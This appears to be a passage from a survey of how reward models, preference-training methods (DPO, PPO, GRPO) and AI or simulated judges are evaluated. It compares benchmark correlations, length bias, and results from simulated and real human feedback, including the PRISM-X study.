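Benchmark scores are most informative about *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt, on seven tests that included maths, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and their results on these tests was 0.87.

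The scores are a much poorer guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues also used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Low-scoring reward models gave poor results, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 generally worked about equally well. Some top scorers did much worse, because they came from a different model family than the language model or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. An earlier study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found a similar plateau. A language model trained with a reward model that scored 61.0 on RewardBench averaged 62.2 on 11 tests, while one trained with a reward model that scored 79.8 averaged 61.6.

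Frick and colleagues checked their test set against human votes. Nine reward models each labelled responses to the same 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each set of labels to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the models' responses. The best copy scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model, which means it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original.

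Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77, while RewardBench scores had a negative correlation. But with only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, by a standard approximation. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine models, so the highest correlation may partly reflect chance. RewardBench was at a further disadvantage because the researchers had chosen reward models that already scored well on it, which left little variation to predict from.

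Papers on several newer test sets report better predictions of downstream performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge responses for individual users, reports a much higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks have. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests six aspects of preference separately and reports a strong correlation with the performance of trained models. For counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The published p-values imply that only about nine reward models were compared, so that difference could easily be chance.

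*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. It gives credit for a correct choice only if the reasons are also sound, so a reward model that picks the right response because it is longer gets no credit. On one dataset, reward models' scores under this rule had a correlation of 0.947 with the performance of the language models trained with them, while accuracy alone was a weak predictor.

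### Why an accurate reward model can give a weak signal

In control tasks, accurate reward models sometimes trained poor agents. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason why the same can happen with language models. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance* over the policy's own responses:

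$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\right)^2\right]$$

where r̄ is the average reward of those responses. Consider two invented reward models and a policy that gives good, fair and poor responses equally often, and gibberish almost never.

| Response | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
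| Fair | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | – | 0.00007 | 0.20 |

In the simplest version of policy-gradient training, each response has one adjustable number, its logit, which determines its probability. A training step of size 1 changes the logit by

$$\pi(y)\left(r(y) - \bar r\right)$$

One training step raises the probability of a good response from 33.3% to 33.4% with model A and to 40.7% with model B. The policy's average true reward grows by about 0.001 with A and 0.053 with B, even though B wrongly ranks poor responses above fair ones. A's signal is weak because almost all of its score range separates gibberish from everything else, and the policy hardly ever writes gibberish. Multiplying A's scores by a large number would strengthen the signal, but researchers usually put reward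 models on a common scale.

A would be the better choice for best-of-N sampling. Only the order of the responses matters there, so A always picks the best one available, while B picks a poor response over a fair one if there is no good one. This may partly explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results so much better than PPO results.

Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount. With other quantities fixed, this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

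The researchers also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for the ground truth. Five learned reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. A sixth was an altered copy of the ground truth that ranked responses in the same order but gave them closer scores. This made it perfectly accurate, yet the true reward rose more slowly with it than with less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to demonstrate the effect.

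Accuracy becomes more important as training continues, because the policy has more time to exploit errors. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model raised that model's own score the most, but didn't raise the true reward the most. The best reward model also depended on which language model it was training, so one leaderboard can't identify the best choice for every language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are less harmful than others. Model B's mistake about fair and poor responses does little damage because good responses score so much higher than either.

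### AlpacaFarm

Early comparisons of whole training methods were difficult because each comparison needed new human feedback. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human annotators with 13 simulated ones, built by giving different prompts to several language models. It reversed their preferences 25% of the time to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels.

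Every method started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used preferences on the same 10,000 instructions. The score was the win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 other instructions. PPO did best of the training methods, raising the win rate from 44% to 55%.

Dubois and colleagues then repeated the training with human feedback and had people judge the results. The two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models the researchers had trained themselves. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% and 66%). But its answers were too consistent, and training on them did not reproduce the over-optimisation that occurred with human feedback.

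### DPO against reinforcement learning

Like contrastive preference learning, DPO can favour responses that nobody judged. In an example from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), the data compare only two responses, and DPO can reach its lowest loss while giving 90% of the probability to a third response. PPO's penalty prevents this if the reference policy never gives that response.

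Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same preference data for both. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher across 11 tests. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best dataset had AI-written ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, averaged into one score. The worst came from Chatbot Arena votes and cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because voters often preferred the more toxic answer.

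A newer comparison shows that the ranking can depend on the size of the model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs with one family of models, Qwen 2.5, using the same code, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The preference pairs were the models' own answers, with no human judgements. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

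| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 58.0 | Not tested |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length. It ranked last at the smaller size and first at the larger one. Li trained the largest models with a less resource-intensive method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, but this made little difference at an intermediate size.

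Much of the reversal seems to come from formatting. The main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. Under a more lenient check, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters falls by 4.9 points and the imitation model's rises by 3.9, so both are close to 81%. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 10.7% under the strict check and 62.9% under the lenient one. A benchmark can therefore measure something other than the ability it is meant to test, even when its answers can be checked objectively.

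Li also compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. The methods may still differ, because even a variant that scored 4.1 points higher than DPO missed the threshold for significance. The spread between methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.5 points on harder maths problems and 0.5 points on general reasoning.

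### Online against offline

PPO differs from ordinary DPO both in its loss and in learning from newly generated responses, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated these differences by running DPO with different delays between updates to the model that writes the responses. It also tested online group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages, or differences from the average, are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.

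All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained separate models for maths, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where the same reward model scored every method's responses. GPT-4o then judged the chat models' responses to give each model a length-corrected win rate.

| Training | Maths accuracy (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
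| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, responses from a model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Fresh responses mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, and they didn't have to come from the latest model. But "online" here means new responses with automatic scores, so the study doesn't show how much a developer would gain by asking people for new judgements throughout training.

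An earlier Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), also found a clear advantage for online methods. Neither the quality of the offline data nor its coverage of possible responses could explain the gap on its own. Models trained offline were better at telling which of two responses people would prefer, but worse at writing good ones.

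*CroCo* (2026), which studies preference training across languages, found the opposite. Offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. Both used the same external reward model. *CroCo* attributes the difference to online training giving the policy repeated chances to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses the model's scores only once, to label the data. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model for chat and saw large gains from online training. Which method works better may depend on how well the reward model scores the policy's new responses.

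### Ratings against comparisons of text

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons of the same responses. They turned the ratings into preferences, so that a response rated 5 beats one rated 4 and equal ratings count as a tie.

| Relation between ratings and direct comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
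| A tie in one and a preference in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People's ratings and comparisons disagreed in nearly 60% of cases, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. Some would probably have occurred even if the form of feedback had stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. The overall rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the form of feedback changes people's preferences.

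The form of feedback affected evaluation more clearly. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses from the same language model. People judged the chosen responses against those of Davinci003.

| Method of evaluation | Gain in win rate, trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, trained on comparisons |
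|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The model trained on comparisons looks more than twice as good as the one trained on ratings when the evaluator compares responses directly. That advantage disappears when the evaluator rates responses instead, though the ratings-trained model's 0.7-point lead is too small to mean much. The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator. Most language-model benchmarks report win rates from direct comparisons, so they may favour methods that learn from comparisons.

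### Judges that prefer long answers

AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark with an AI judge, now corrects for this with a method from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the method fits a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. It then calculates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and the regression attributes 0.30 of this to length. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

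An LLM judge can rank many models well and still get individual win rates wrong. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) instructed GPT-4 to write in different ways and compared the judge's win rates with people's.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | AI judge | AI judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
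| Improve quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The corrected figures were further from people's judgements in all three cases, and they ranked the detailed answers above the higher-quality ones. People also preferred the longer answers here, perhaps because the concise ones left out useful information, and the correction removes that preference along with the judge's bias. The paper instead compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, and the judge's win rates were then within about 1.1 points of people's.

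Besides being biased by length, a judge may favour whichever response it reads first, so Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference changed.

In experiments by Oh and colleagues, win rates rose while a model's responses became empty. Even a win rate corrected for length can rise while a model loses ability. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on chat, its length-controlled win rate rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, but its maths accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together gave a win rate of 65.6% and a maths accuracy of 57.3%.

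## Do results with simulated people hold for real people?

Most of the scores in these benchmarks come from simulated teachers, which are either scripted programs or AI models. A *scripted* teacher, like the six in B-Pref, reads the hidden reward and uses it to answer, with or without added mistakes. An AI model, often a language model told to play a particular person, has no hidden reward to read and has to predict what that person would prefer. Both kinds can be wrong about how people answer, but an AI model can also be wrong about what they want.

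### Human labels against scripted labels

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons and, separately, on error-free scripted ones. They used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

| Task | Result with human labels |
|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | Clearly better than with scripted labels |
| Other robot tasks | Between half as efficient as scripted labels and equally efficient |
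| Enduro (a racing game) | Better than training on the game's own score with a similar algorithm |
| Q\*bert | The agent never got past the first level |
| Most Atari games | Similar to scripted labels or slightly worse |

The scripted teacher should have an advantage, because the same hidden reward produced its labels and scored the agents. Agents trained on human labels still scored higher on Ant, because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. This guided learning better than the hidden reward's small bonus for standing upright. In Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the game's score at first, but people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking.

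On many of the other games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because people made mistakes, contractors labelling the same run disagreed, and their uneven pace concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. In Q\*bert, short clips may have been hard to judge. These comparisons are rough, because each human result is a single run, while the scripted results average three or five runs. One of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robot tasks.

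Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison in *Uni-RLHF*. They hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning and built 30 datasets of human feedback, 29 of which contain 2,000 comparisons each. The tasks include walking robots, mazes, a robot hand, driving and Atari games.

The workers received detailed instructions and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in some queries they had answered themselves, and discarded labels from workers who got too many of these wrong. In a trial on a left-turn driving task, the examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and agreement with the researchers reached 98%. The results therefore apply to trained and filtered workers, whose answers are probably more consistent than those of ordinary users.

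On the walking, maze and robot-hand tasks, Yuan and colleagues trained agents with three offline algorithms and two kinds of reward model. One was a simple network that scores each step separately, and the other was a transformer that takes earlier steps into account and gives some steps more weight than others. With the simple network, scripted labels led to a higher average score than crowd labels in eight of nine comparisons, but with the transformer, crowd labels led to the higher average in six of nine.

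The choice of network could matter more than who gave the labels. On one walking dataset, the same crowd labels led to a score of 26.3 with the simple network and 84.1 with the transformer, while scripted labels led to 86.0 and 80.3. A benchmark with a scripted teacher would therefore have made the simple network look better than it was with people. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer picks out key events, much as people do, which fits the earlier finding that people don't judge a clip just by adding up its rewards. However, many of the differences between averages were small, and each score comes from only three runs. With one of the three algorithms, scripted labels also stayed ahead under both networks.

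Shin and colleagues found that an agent does almost as well with a constant reward on some of these datasets. Similar scores for human and scripted labels mean little on those datasets, because the labels hardly affect the result. The Atari and driving tasks are more informative. The table shows game scores for the first three tasks and success rates for the rest.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
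|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Driving on a straight road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Turning left at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

Crowd labels did at least as well as scripted labels on every task except the last, where the difference was within the margin of error. They may have done better in Breakout because a person can see which player is in the better position when nobody scores in either of two short clips, while a scripted teacher has to call the clips equal. The Q\*bert result is the opposite of the one from 2017, perhaps because Yuan and colleagues asked workers to play each game for at least ten minutes first, and because their agents learned from recordings of fairly competent play.

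The hand-written driving reward had eight parts and took many rounds of adjustment. Crowd labels matched it on average, but the workers had instructions that listed rules in order of priority, starting with reaching the destination and avoiding collisions. Part of the labels' benefit therefore came from a better statement of the goal, which someone still had to write.

Some conclusions from scripted teachers seem to carry over to people. With B-Pref's scripted teachers, choosing queries by ensemble disagreement had worked better than choosing them at random. Yuan and colleagues repeated this comparison with 100 new human labels per method on two tasks. Choosing by disagreement raised the score from 47.0 to 64.4 in a maze and from 42.8 to 63.3 with a hopping robot.

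A scripted teacher bases its answers on a task's reward function, so it can't test the tasks that need human feedback most, which have no such function. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and could check the result only by watching it. Yuan and colleagues trained a walking robot whose movement could be set to look more or less human. Five people watched three clips without knowing which setting each one used. All five picked out the most human-like clip, and four picked out the least human-like one.

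### An AI model that judges pictures

A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, needs only a description of the task. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna compare or rank camera images from three simulated robot-arm tasks. They tried eight ways of asking for preferences and learning from them, with five runs each.

| Task | Success with the AI teacher, worst to best method | Success with a ground-truth teacher |
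|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74% to 92% | 86% |
| Close a door | 39% to 54% | 100% |
| Press a button | 7% to 45% | 88% |

The AI teacher was as good as the ground truth on the drawer task but far behind it on the other two, even though the researchers had picked tasks where success is easy to see, moved the camera closer to the object, and made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view. The models they tried struggled with more complex scenes, especially those that involved grasping. A smaller open model produced no successful policies in early tests.

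One method used 728 pairwise queries per run. At three to five seconds each, a person could answer them in 36 to 61 minutes. For a single robot task, better answers may be worth an hour of someone's time. The AI teacher is more useful when researchers need hundreds of runs.

### Four chatbots and 530 returning people

Developers of personalised chatbots often test them on language models that play users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same experiment with real people and with simulated versions of them. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot responses for an earlier dataset, PRISM, and described how they wanted an AI system to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four models:

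- The **base** model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no further training.
- The **pooled** model was the base model after DPO on everyone's ratings.
- The **personal** model was also trained on these ratings, but it had a way to represent each individual.
- The **prompted** model received a description of the person in its instructions, either their demographic details alone or together with a summary of their preferences. Half the participants had a version with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.

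The personal model places ten learned vectors before each prompt, as if they were extra words. Each person's vectors are a weighted mixture of a shared set, so the model can apply what it learns from one person to others with similar tastes. Its training loss has two parts:

$$-\alpha \ln \sigma\left(\hat r_u(x,y_w) - \hat r_u(x,y_l)\right) - (1-\alpha) \ln \sigma\left(\hat r_0(x,y_w) - \hat r_0(x,y_l)\right)$$

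Here r̂_u is DPO's implied reward when the model uses person u's vectors, and r̂_0 is the implied reward when it uses a generic user's vectors. The first part fits each person's choices using that person's vectors, and the second fits the same choices using the generic user's vectors, which the model uses for strangers. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

Participants didn't know which model was which. They wrote one opening message, picked the best of four responses, and then talked to all four models for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked and rated the models and said how much they would pay for each. They did this four times, on an open topic, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. The last three columns of the table compare each model with the base model.

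| Model | Chosen after the first response | Odds of ranking first | Rating out of 100 | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.7 times as high | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 times as high | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 times as high | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on human preferences clearly helped, but training on each person's own preferences added little to training on everyone's pooled preferences. Ratings differed by 1.5 points out of 100, and the difference in rankings wasn't statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences. The pooled model may also have adapted to individuals indirectly, since people who ask about similar things in a similar style may like similar answers.

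Response length explains part of the ranking. Each extra 100 characters in the first response raised the odds that someone chose it by 57%, and both trained models wrote longer responses. After a correction for length, the personal model kept a significant lead over the base model, the pooled model's lead shrank much more, and most of the prompted model's disadvantage disappeared. The prompts were simple and the models small, so the experiment doesn't show that prompting works badly in the largest commercial systems.

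### The same experiment with simulated people

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and self-described values and preferences. In one version, the simulator ranked the models after reading the real person's four conversations. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations with them.

The researchers measured agreement on individual rankings with Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs. To calculate τ, they counted the pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracted the pairs put in opposite orders, and divided that difference by six. τ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. To estimate a realistic upper limit, they compared each person's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings.

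| Measure | People | Simulator that read the person's conversations | Simulator that held its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the four models | – | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Average τ with the person's ranking | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Same favourite as the person | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Ranked the first model shown as best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last model shown as best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

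A τ of 0.22 means that the simulator put about 3.7 of the six pairs in the same order as the person, and a τ of 0.11 means about 3.3. Random guessing would get 3 right, and people's own ratings, which serve as the upper limit, got about 4.7. That limit may be too high, because people gave both answers within minutes of each other and might agree with themselves less after a month.

The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are each based on only four models, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The simulator that was given people's conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personal one, while real people ranked the personal one higher. Both simulators correctly showed that preference training helped, but they were unreliable on whether personal training added anything.

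### Right about methods, wrong about people

A simulator can rank methods correctly even if it has no information about individuals. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer model A and 40 prefer model B. A simulator that picks A at random 60% of the time, whichever person it is simulating, will reproduce the overall result. But it will match an individual's answer only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

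Position bias can also cancel out when the order of the models is random. Suppose that half of the time the simulator picks whichever model comes first, and otherwise it picks model A with a probability of 60%. If the order is random, it picks A 55% of the time, so A still wins, but by a smaller margin. If model B always comes first, it picks A only 30% of the time, so B wrongly wins. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order; otherwise, their simulators could have produced a very different ranking.

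A simulator's biases don't cancel out when they favour one method over another. The simulators and the people were about equally influenced by length and flattery, but people tended to prefer models that behaved like a friend, while the simulator that held its own conversations did not. A test with that simulator would miss this preference and underrate a training method that made a chatbot warmer. People's preference in a short test doesn't show that such behaviour is good for them.

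Overall accuracy may be enough for a developer choosing one training method for everyone, if the methods differ clearly. It isn't enough for testing personalisation, which aims to predict how one person differs from another, or when a minority matters, like the students in the earlier example who need information about grants. A simulator that gives everyone the majority's answer can rank the methods correctly and still be wrong about all of those students.

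### Simulated users change the conversation

The models also behaved differently when the simulator generated its own conversations. Simulated users kept to general subjects such as universal basic income and remote work, while real people also raised abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and recent news that was not in GPT-4o's training data. Simulated users were also much more like one another than real people were, especially when they talked about their emotional wellbeing.

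Simulated users also wrote differently from real people. An AI grader scored users' messages from 1 to 10 and gave real people 7.3 for naturalness and simulated users 2.3. For excessive agreement and praise, real people scored 1.2 and simulated users 3.4. The models' replies to simulated users were in turn more flattering, more specific and much more opinionated than their replies to real people.

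The differences also affected how conversations developed. With real people, a more flattering message from the user tended to lead to a more flattering reply from the model, but with simulated users it tended to lead to a less flattering one. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore miss a problem that grows over a long conversation with a person. Testing on a fixed set of human conversations avoids this, but it can't show how people would have responded to a new model's replies.

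### People's answers also depend on the measure

Different measures of what people prefer can disagree, so the human results don't provide a single correct answer either. People's ratings and the prices they offered gave the same favourite 72% of the time. Their stated preferences and their behaviour, such as which model they replied to first, agreed only 30% to 39% of the time. Two unrelated choices among four models would agree 25% of the time. Behaviour is a noisy measure, because someone may reply first to a model that has confused them. But a simulator trained to reproduce people's ratings could still predict their behaviour poorly.

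A test with 30 people also gave partly different results from a simulation. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) compares three ways to learn what someone wants from a household assistant. The paper's own method, CLIPR, turns a conversation into written rules. GATE, from Li and colleagues, uses the transcript directly, and CIPHER learns from corrections. The table shows how often each method chose the option the user wanted.

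| Method | Kitchen tasks, simulated user | Similar kitchen tasks, real people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| CIPHER (better version in simulation) | 72.8% | 61.4% |
| GATE | 64.0% | 69.5% |

CLIPR came first both times, but second and third place changed. The task sets and some of the settings also differed, so the simulated user may not be the cause. Still, the results suggest that a simulation is more reliable for finding a clear winner than for ranking the rest.

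### Learning from a person's past judgements

A description of someone may leave out what matters to their choices, so a simulator might do better with examples of those choices. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tested this with 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators. The annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could prefer either response or stay neutral. Four language models predicted each annotator's judgements on new pairs after seeing one to eight of that annotator's earlier judgements. In some versions, the models also saw the annotator's spoken explanations or a record of how they had used the screen.

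On average, the examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% for harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% for helpfulness. The explanations helped most. With eight explained examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% for harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% for helpfulness. Screen records generally made the predictions worse.

Some of this improvement was specific to the individual, since accuracy was 3 to 4 percentage points lower when the examples came from a different annotator. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models predicted that annotator's exact answer about 36% of the time, compared with 0% for a simulator that always gave the majority's answer.

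However, across all settings, the method wasn't significantly better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer. If an annotator answers "neutral" on half of all pairs, that guess is right half the time, even though it ignores the responses. A test of personal simulation should include this baseline, just as a test of reward learning should include a baseline with zero reward.

People who often disagreed with the others were harder to simulate, as were those who often stayed neutral, at least for helpfulness. Personal simulation therefore tends to be least accurate for people a pooled model already represents badly. GPT-4o and the models He and colleagues used are now well behind the best available, and newer methods train simulators specifically to imitate people. These advances may have narrowed the gap, so the figures could be out of date.

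### What simulation is good for

The human part of PRISM-X took about 460 hours of participants' time and cost about £5,500 at £12 an hour. Testing a new model would need a new round. AlpacaFarm's simulated labels cost about a fiftieth as much as human ones. Low cost also makes it possible to test many variations, as when He and colleagues compared 64 settings using 161,280 simulated judgements.

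Simulated teachers also make experiments easier to repeat. A researcher can give ten algorithms the same teacher and run each ten times, whereas people get tired, learn from earlier questions and drop out.

A scripted teacher also has a known reward and known flaws. Researchers can make it wrong exactly 10% of the time and measure how far the learned reward moves from the true one. When a real person gives an unexpected answer, researchers can't be sure whether it is a mistake or a preference they hadn't anticipated. Simulation allows tests that would be unpleasant or unreasonable to run on people. For example, Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user contradict its own preferences and keep changing its answers, to check that CLIPR would reject bad updates to its rules.

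These advantages make simulation most useful for finding faults, studying one kind of error at a time and narrowing down the methods to test. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the options, starting conversations from current news and adjusting simulated users until they write more like people. Developers can also run a small human study on the same material to see which of the simulated results hold for real people. Even several hundred participants may not be enough to distinguish two methods that perform as similarly as personal and pooled training did in PRISM-X.
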